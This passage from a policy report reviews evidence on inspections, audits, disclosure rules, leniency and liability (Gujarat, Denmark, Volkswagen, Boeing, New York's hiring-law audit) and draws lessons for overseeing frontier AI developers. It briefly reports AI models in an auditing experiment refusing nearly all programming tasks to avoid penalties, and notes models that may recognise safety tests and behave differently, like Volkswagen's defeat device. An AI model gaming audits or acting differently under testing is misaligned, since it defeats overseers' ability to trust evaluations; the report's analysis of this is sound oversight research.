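That comparison probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not selected within three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. An inspection cost the agency about 3,400 dollars, or roughly 1,400 dollars for each injury prevented.

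Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most. This agrees with the result from Gujarat, but the researchers could identify these workplaces only because the agency had used a lottery that sent inspectors to so many different ones. If an agency inspects only where it expects problems, it learns little about other workplaces.

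Levine told Congress that the California study could not measure how the threat of an inspection affects companies that inspectors never visit. The federal lottery could not measure this either. In both studies, companies became safer after inspectors visited, perhaps because they learned about a hazard. Becker's condition, however, concerns how a possible inspection affects a company that has not had one.

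### Announcing the audit in advance

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a trial that tested the threat of an audit in more than 600 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. Normally a project had a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for some villages to learn in advance that an audit was certain. Independent engineers then estimated what each finished road should have cost, and Olken compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The announcement reduced the missing money by about 8 percentage points, and the savings exceeded the cost of the audits.

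Olken also tried encouraging ordinary villagers to monitor the projects. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, probably because workers know whether they have been paid and have a stake in it, while few people can tell how much rock lies under a finished road.

The trial tested certain audits rather than random ones, so it doesn't show what a moderate risk of an audit would achieve. Conner (2007), in *Crushing Corruption*, quotes Olken's opinion that a prominent letter announcing a 20 percent chance of an audit would also make people more accountable.

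Evidence from Denmark supports this, within limits. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, selected more than 40,000 taxpayers and had the tax authority thoroughly audit a random half of them. The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen people from both halves a letter warning of a possible audit. The letters changed how much income people declared, and letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. But they affected only income that the authority could learn about only from the taxpayer.

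The audits in the first year suggest why. Taxpayers evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of the income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the authority, but on 37 percent of the income that only they could report. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2 percent. On these figures, the 5 percent that nobody else reported accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion. Audits can miss undeclared income, in which case the true share would be higher.

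*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the American economics institute NBER, reports the researchers' conclusion that rich countries have little tax evasion mainly because cheating is difficult, and much less because people are reluctant to cheat. The Danish tax authority did not have to threaten most people with an audit, because a false declaration would have contradicted a document it already held.

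### Laboratory games

In theory, more severe punishment in the inspection game should make inspectors check less often and leave the rate of cheating unchanged. Heiko Rauhut tested this in a 2009 laboratory experiment where participants could steal from each other and inspectors could pay to check on them. When punishment was more severe, inspectors did check less often, but participants also stole less, contrary to the theory.

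People in such games tend to respond to their own payoffs, although the theory predicts that they will respond to the inspector's. In the earlier example, where a fifth of companies still cheated after the fine doubled, real people would probably have cheated less when the fine doubled. It is less clear that a company would, since it can hire lawyers to estimate its chance of getting caught and has far more money at stake than a student in an experiment.

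Agarwal and colleagues found a different overreaction when they used AI models as players. When they trained the model that solved programming problems without also training the auditor, it eventually declined to attempt nearly all of the problems. A regulator faces a similar risk if companies can avoid a penalty by giving up useful work.

Maria Bigoni and co-authors tested leniency and rewards in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012). Participants in Stockholm and Rome played the managers of competing firms, who repeatedly set prices and could agree to keep them high. When the experimenters introduced fines without leniency, fewer cartels formed, but the remaining ones charged more. To punish partners who broke the agreement, participants reported them, even though those who reported were fined too. Fear of being reported made the surviving agreements more stable.

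Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but stabilised those that formed, and the customers of the remaining cartels paid more. An authority that only counted cartels would have thought the fines were a success. Leniency for participants who reported a cartel deterred more cartels than fines alone, but it also stabilised the ones that formed. Prices fell only when participants could earn a reward for reporting, and they then reported cartels systematically.

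The results also differed between Stockholm and Rome, so the best policy may depend on local attitudes to informing. Participants in these games could report a rival by pressing a button, but an engineer who reports an employer risks losing their job and perhaps their career. A real reward would therefore have to be much larger relative to what the informant gives up.

### From factories to frontier developers

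The finding about who chooses and pays auditors is the most likely to apply to AI. Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, not just the one for pollution audits. They suggest that auditors may guard their reputations better where there are only a few of them, as is likely in AI, but add that in recent American history this has not been enough without oversight. Where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, they think assignments should last more than a year. Longer assignments would suit AI companies, because an outsider could hardly learn their systems in a few days.

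The sums would have to change for audits of frontier AI developers. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees (about 350 dollars) more per audit than the least accurate. The factories were small or medium-sized, and a day's delay cost them little compared with what it might cost a frontier developer. If a failed audit could hold up a release worth 10 million dollars, the developer could offer an auditor far more than any such bonus to pass it. The threat of losing all future work would then have to provide most of the incentive for accuracy that the bonus provided in India.

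Repeat measurements are also harder for AI. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days after the auditor and expect a similar reading unless the factory has changed something. If a safety test is noisy, or the model recognises the test, a mismatch between the two results is weaker evidence that the auditor lied. Repeat checks would work better on things that stay fixed, such as a saved copy of the model, the stored answers from the first test or the dated record of who approved a release.

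A trial like those on workplace safety could not measure severe harm from frontier AI. If each of five developers had a 2 percent chance of causing a severe accident in any year, there would be one such accident every ten years on average. Inspections that reduced the risk by 9 percent, as in the American workplaces, would prevent one accident about every 110 years. Even with more than 13,000 dangerous workplaces, the federal study's main result narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence.

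Researchers could instead measure whether developers' reports are accurate, which was the first thing that changed in Gujarat. Five companies are too few even for this comparison, but each produces many test results, logs and incident records. A regulator could visit all five and choose at random which records to check in detail. It could also run ordinary trials among the thousands of businesses that build products on frontier models. Those trials would show whether the businesses report honestly but would reveal little about what happens inside the developers' laboratories.

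The Danish result suggests looking for third parties who already hold the relevant facts. A cloud company knows how much computing power a developer rents from it, and business customers see some of a model's failures. A regulator could compare their reports with the developer's, much as the Danish authority compares a tax return with an employer's figures. But neither cloud companies nor customers would normally know that a developer had skipped a safety test, and a developer with its own data centres has no cloud company to report on it. Much of what AI rules are meant to govern therefore resembles the 5 percent of Danish income that only the taxpayer could report.

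## Records from other industries

Lawmakers rarely assign rules at random, so most evidence on these designs comes from comparing companies before and after a law took effect. How reliable that evidence is depends on whether researchers can find similar companies that the law did not cover, and on who produced the figures.

### Published pollution figures

A 1986 law requires American factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the results as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law relies on publicity and sets no limit on releases. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, report that some managers were shocked to find their company at or near the top of the first list of polluters, and then set goals and began monitoring.

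Reported releases have since fallen. EPA's *Toxic chemical releases have declined 21% in 10 years* (2024) finds that manufacturers' releases fell by 9 percent between 2013 and 2022, while the value they added to the economy grew by 14 percent. But the inventory covers the whole country, so researchers cannot compare these factories with similar ones outside it. EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes the largest part of the decline to metal mines putting less waste on land, and warns that production levels and raw materials also affect the total. Ordinary regulation may also explain some of the decline. A study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, attributes some of the reduction to limits on other pollutants.

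The reporting thresholds also exaggerate the decline. If a plant must report only when it uses more than 10,000 pounds of a chemical, and it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases drop to zero although it pollutes almost as much as before. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), a progress report on Harvard research that the agency funded, estimates that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts. Pollution rankings that ignore the effect could also put a plant in the wrong quarter 45 percent of the time.

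Some of the reported figures also look wrong. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. It also tested the reports against Benford's law, which holds that in many natural sets of numbers about 30 percent of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. Reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead reports had become more accurate.

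*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) is more reassuring. It found that total releases at 7,684 sites fitted the law, and took this as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread. However, it pooled all the chemicals, so problems with one or two might not show. Benford's law also cannot detect underreporting by a constant proportion, because the first digits would still fit if every plant reported half its true emissions.

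Estimates like these can be too low without anyone lying. ProPublica's *EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution. Real Emissions Are Far Worse* found that for decades some large polluters used estimating methods that the government knew were often unreliable. In 2023 EPA made 20 plants install air monitors around their perimeters. According to *Air Pollution Monitors Record Much Higher Pollution Than Estimates for Coke Plants* (2025), a blog post on the investigation, all 20 had underestimated their emissions. Benzene levels at a coke plant near Pittsburgh were 30 times the estimate, and levels of another chemical at a Louisiana plant were 156 times the estimate. EPA acknowledged a "discrepancy" to ProPublica (2025). The 20 plants were not a random sample. However, Padilla, Peters and colleagues (2024) compared measurements with regulators' models for 79 air pollutants at 489 sites,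 and they also report that measured levels generally tended to exceed modelled ones.

The inventory probably made some companies pollute less, but nobody can say by how much, because the main record of its success is the companies' own estimates.

### Restaurant grades and surgeon report cards

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants post the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors assigned these grades, whereas the factories in the pollution inventory reported on themselves.

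Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County using inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score until the cards were introduced, after which an A brought in 5 percent more than a B. Some cities in the county delayed making display mandatory, and restaurants there improved almost as much, as the theory of unravelling predicts. But those restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

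Higher scores could mean that inspectors had become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 to 83 percent by 2003, but it also describes grade inflation in San Diego. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at an outcome that inspectors could not influence, and found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited this finding in 61 percent of the debates that researchers could identify.

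*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the evidence that restaurant grading reduced hospital admissions in Los Angeles did not hold up. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, and admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from that peak when grading began. Northern California had no such outbreak, so it was a poor comparison.

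Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of southern California, where no county had changed its grading rules. In a later replication, the method showed a fall of about 27 percent in Los Angeles after displaying grades became compulsory, and the same fall in the counties without new grades. When they corrected the method and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

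Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, that admissions fell relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, and suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and then spread. But the apparent effect was equally large everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of Los Angeles County's roughly 20,000 restaurants. The outbreak also had a well-documented source, a single egg ranch, and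 egg producers had since adopted stricter safety measures.

Handan-Nader and Ho make the stronger case. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it remains likely that customers noticed the grades and restaurants tried to earn better ones. It is much less certain that fewer people fell ill. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study with more favourable results, which compared the city with the rest of New York State. That study relies on a similar assumption, that illness in the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

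Report cards for heart surgery had a worse side effect. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after bypass operations, which a hospital could lower by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. If a surgeon treats 90 patients with a 2 percent risk of death and ten with a 20 percent risk, the expected death rate is 3.8 percent. Refusing the ten lowers it to 2 percent. The states adjusted their figures for patients' health, but a surgeon can often see risks that are not in the records.

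David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards were published. They found that hospitals became more selective, as Kim and Martin (2021) also note, and that sicker patients fared worse. They concluded that the report cards reduced social welfare, at least in the short run. The main threat to this conclusion is that heart treatment was changing quickly and may have changed differently in the two states than elsewhere. An AI developer that had to publish a safety score could similarly choose easier tests.

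### Planning laws

The Massachusetts planning law on toxic chemicals requires a state-authorised planner to certify each plan a factory makes, but it does not require the factory to carry the plan out. By the end of the 1990s, 14 states had broadly similar planning laws.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those in states that required plants to plan with those elsewhere. Toxic releases fell further at plants that had to plan, and those plants were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals per plant. The advantage lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded, possibly because plants found the cheap improvements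 when they made their first plans and had fewer left to find later.

The study's main weakness is that it measures pollution using the Toxics Release Inventory, and planning may have taught plants to estimate their releases differently or encouraged them to slip below the reporting thresholds. States that pass planning laws may also pressure polluters in other ways. Still, the study found that plants changed their processes, which makes it less likely that the whole effect came from changes in reporting.

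Coglianese and Nash describe other programmes with weaker results. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary EPA scheme in 1998 and could show large improvements since 1992, but many of these had happened before the scheme began. Another study asked managers at 3,200 factories to rate their own factory's performance. Factories whose customers required them to adopt an environmental management system reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but no improvement in other areas. The water in Boston's Charles River became much cleaner after EPA set a public goal for it, but researchers gave much of the credit to the inspections and penalties that followed.

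### Tests that passed

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed every official emissions test in the United States for years. Their software detected tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during a test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

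Outsiders found the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, which the company had not prepared for. A research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, with portable measuring equipment. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the BMW generally met it. The group published the results in 2014, and California's regulator then ran its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults until regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. It admitted the deception in September 2015.

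More frequent official tests would not have helped, because Volkswagen's cars would have passed those too. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model that recognises a safety test, although Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately and a model may learn the behaviour in training.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a required review can fail when a company controls what the reviewers know. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, partly because those employees understood the aircraft better. Boeing added a system called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. During development, engineers made MCAS about four times as powerful as originally designed. Some FAA officials who reviewed the aircraft did not know about the change.

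Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. As a result, the group left MCAS out of its report, and airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention it.

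These two cases don't show how often certification fails. Many aircraft certified under similar delegation have excellent safety records, and cars that meet their emissions limits are rarely written about. But the cases do show that a long record of passed tests is weak evidence when the company can tell what the tests will cover or decides what the examiner sees.

### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. That crew reported the problem to United, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

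The FAA set up a programme that encouraged pilots to report their own mistakes, but few trusted an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received more than two million reports.

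A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years cannot use it.

European law relies more on mandatory reporting. Under a 2014 regulation, pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report specified safety events within 72 hours. Governments generally may not punish unintentional violations that they learn about only through these reports, and employers may not retaliate against staff for what a report reveals. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

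Both systems produce a great deal of information that inspectors would otherwise miss. Their effect on safety is harder to establish, because better aircraft, training and air traffic control also made flying safer. The number of reports doesn't establish it either, because that number also depends on how willing pilots are to report.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for reporting harmful events involving AI because, they argue, even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent all of them. Experience in aviation suggests that it matters whom reporting protects. A pilot who reports a mistake protects their own licence and might prevent a crash in which they would die. An AI company that reports an incident may lose customers, while the harm that the report could prevent may fall on someone else.

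### Discounts for companies

The US Justice Department strengthened its leniency programme for cartels in 1993. Since then, the first company to confess before an investigation begins has automatically escaped criminal charges, along with its cooperating staff. Applications for leniency rose sharply.

A rise in discovered cartels could mean better detection or more cartels. Nathan Miller's 2009 article *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* works out how discoveries would change over time under each explanation. Suppose there are 100 cartels, the authority finds 10 percent of them a year, and ten new ones form each year. If leniency raises the detection rate to 16 percent and cuts new cartels to four a year, the authority finds 16 in the first year, and discoveries then decline towards four a year as the number of cartels shrinks. If leniency improves both detection and deterrence, discoveries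 should therefore rise sharply and then fall below their old level.

Miller found this pattern in 20 years of American cases. The estimates imply that leniency raised the detection rate by about 62 percent and reduced cartel formation by about 59 percent. The main threat to these estimates is that the whole country changed its policy at once, so there was no comparison group. Courts also imposed much larger fines in the 1990s, which may have deterred some cartels. The later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels learned to hide better.

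Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy, which dates from 1995, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. EPA can still collect any profit the company made from the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations, those that caused serious harm, and those that legally required monitoring would have revealed.

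Thousands of companies have used EPA's Audit Policy to disclose violations, but mostly minor ones. In 2004 Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the typical disclosure concerned a reporting or record-keeping failure and was less serious than the violations EPA found itself. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2008 that factories were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or were watching them closely. Regulators tend to inspect factories they suspect, so those factories may have had more to disclose. But the result is consistent with the economic theory of self-reporting, in which a company confesses only when it has enough reason to fear discovery.

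### Liability and small companies

Liability can push dangerous work towards companies that could not pay for the harm. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). Between 1967 and 1980, American courts became much more willing to make companies pay for diseases that appear years after exposure to a dangerous substance. A large company could reduce its liability by leaving the hazardous work to a small one, which might have few assets or no longer exist when workers fell ill.

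Ringleb and Wiggins found that small companies multiplied faster in industries where workers were more exposed to such hazards. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 percent. This estimate assumes that liability caused the difference between industries. But in 1970 Congress passed the law that created a federal workplace safety agency, and President Nixon set up the EPA. Their inspectors may have paid less attention to small companies, which would have been another reason to move hazardous work to them.

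Oil and gas producers in Texas must plug their wells when they finish with them, because an abandoned well can contaminate groundwater. But a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state to pay for the plugging. In the early 2000s the state tried to prevent this by requiring producers to post a bond. If a producer failed to plug its wells, the state could collect from the bond company, so the bond company had a reason to be careful about whom it covered.

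Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines the change. About 6 percent of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average, while the largest 20 percent, which produce most of the oil, did not change theirs. Producers abandoned fewer wells and violated groundwater protection rules less often.

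Other changes in the oil market or in state enforcement could have contributed, but it is not obvious why they would have affected small producers and not large ones. The result is good evidence that financial guarantees can work where bankruptcy is the main problem. Such guarantees depend on the harm being fairly cheap to fix and easy to trace. An inspector can see an unplugged well, the state knows who drilled it, and the cost of plugging it is predictable enough for a bond company to price.

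### Conditions for success

The more convincing successes involved facts that someone outside the company could check, and the pollution-planning states provide direct evidence that this matters. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that filing fees and penalties for not reporting had an effect on plants only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. A related paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, explains that closer monitoring can make reported pollution rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that has been under-reporting may have to report more pollution even while its actual pollution falls.

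The measured result also had to be hard to improve without improving what mattered. An oil producer cannot make an unplugged well look plugged for long. But a hospital could improve its death rate by choosing healthier patients, and a factory could leave the pollution inventory by using slightly less of a chemical.

Self-reporting worked best when staying silent was risky and the protection for reporting was worth having. Cartel members had reason to worry that a partner would confess first, and pilots had reason to worry that a controller had noticed their mistake. Companies that used EPA's audit policy risked less by staying silent about serious violations, and they mainly reported minor ones.

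The early success of the planning laws is a partial exception, because plants could legally ignore their own plans. Many followed them anyway, probably because they found changes that reduced both pollution and costs. A similar law might help an AI developer find cheap safety improvements, but it would be less likely to lead to the delay of a profitable release.

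## Counts of compliance with AI disclosure rules

In the industries described so far, researchers could often check companies' reports against other evidence, such as air monitor readings or hospital records. AI disclosure rules are newer, and most of the evidence on them comes from counting documents. Researchers list what companies should have published, search for it and record what they find. They have examined a New York City law on hiring software especially closely.

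### New York's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people and that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it will assess. Enforcement began in July 2023.

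The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American employers watch for ratios below 0.8 because, under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio that low suggests discrimination that may deserve investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure, although the employer may still be breaking other laws.

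Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, even if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate.

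A single selection can change a small group's impact ratio substantially. In an example that the city published with its rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. With one more selection, the ratio would be 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as these women do, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

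The most important choice in the rules is which tools they cover. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a manager's. If two employers buy the same software, one that gives the score the most weight therefore needs an audit, while one that weighs the score equally with an interview does not. Outsiders cannot see how much weight managers give to a score, so in practice each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

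### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 students at Cornell University to search for the required documents as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list that included leading internship providers and firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites. They saved anything that might be relevant, and the researchers checked it. Fewer than a third of the possible audit reports that students saved were actual audit reports.

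The search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit report.

These counts have limits. Employers that recruit at Cornell offer mostly professional jobs, and hiring software may be more or less common among other employers. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not find notices sent only to applicants. They also searched just four months after enforcement began. When the researchers wrote to the employers to check for missed documents, 26 replied. Two supplied an audit report, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, a response to the law that a count of documents would miss.

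The published results were suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry told the researchers that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

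An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. The fine is at most 500 dollars for a first violation and 1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at 547,500 dollars a year. If the chance of getting caught were 1 percent, the expected penalty would be at most about 5,500 dollars a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. An employer that hides a bad result can also pass for one that never had a result, as in the model of unravelling where some developers have no score to publish.

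### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues could not establish from the search which employers the law covered, so they reject the conclusion that 95 percent of employers broke it. They use the term "null compliance" for this condition, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing document is a violation. They list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice, and only some involve breaking the law.

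| Why a document might be missing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but chose not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
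| It sends notices by email or post | No, if it has also posted its audit results |
| It published the document where few people would look | Possibly, because the rules require audit results to be conspicuous |

A compliance rate is the number of employers that comply divided by the number the law covers. The 18 reports the students found would mean that 90 percent had published if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9 percent if 200 did.

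Some employers also publish when they don't need to. One posted an audit report but argued in a long disclaimer that its software was not a covered tool. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That does not exempt them, because a tool can be covered even when it is only the most important of several factors.

The city could have avoided much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it used a covered tool. Anyone could then have seen which employers had violated the rule by not making a statement, and an employer that wanted to hide its tool would have had to lie. Employers could still have misjudged or misreported how much weight they gave to a score. Companies that sell hiring software know who their customers are, so they could have helped check employers' statements, but Wright and colleagues note that the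 city has no regulatory power over developers based elsewhere.

### The Comptroller's audit

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective".

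The agency mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

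A better helpline would have solved only part of the problem. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or a notice. But applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software assessed them, so employers that skip all three are the least likely to be reported.

The agency examined 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. No tribunal had confirmed these violations, and some companies may have had more than one. Still, the gap is large, and DLA Piper's account suggests one reason is that the agency had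 used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the experts at the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt report that the agency took the 32 names from lists that Cornell researchers and a civil liberties group had compiled of employers that had published bias audits. This makes the result worse, because the agency did not check any employers that had disclosed nothing.

Local Law 144 was supposed to make bias in hiring software visible without requiring the city to inspect the software. But the disclosure rule still depended on somebody noticing when an employer published nothing, and it failed because nobody at the agency was looking. Even where employers had published an audit report, the agency apparently missed most of the problems in it.

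### The city's reply and later changes

In June 2025, just over five months before the audit appeared, the agency's commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received a significant number of complaints. The commissioner said it would continue to take an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

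In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under this law, such evidence would be scarce whether or not violations were common. The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, expert help from the technology office, checks on whether employers renewed their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

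It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had identified. Those refusals matter more than the promises because better complaint handling cannot reveal an employer that nobody knows to complain about, and annual checks work only for employers that have published at least one audit.

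The agency appears to have more power than it has used. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law lets it investigate proactively, though Wright and colleagues believed otherwise. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the agency could probably demand to see how a suspected employer's managers used a score.

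New York also has a new mayor and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that by November 2026 the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the agency contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in a speech in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws.

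The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the agency, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. More staff and a better portal would help with the failures the Comptroller's auditors measured, but the agency would still need a way to find out which employers use covered tools.

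### Scoring promises to the White House

Frontier developers are easier to count than New York employers because they are few and well known. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a model.

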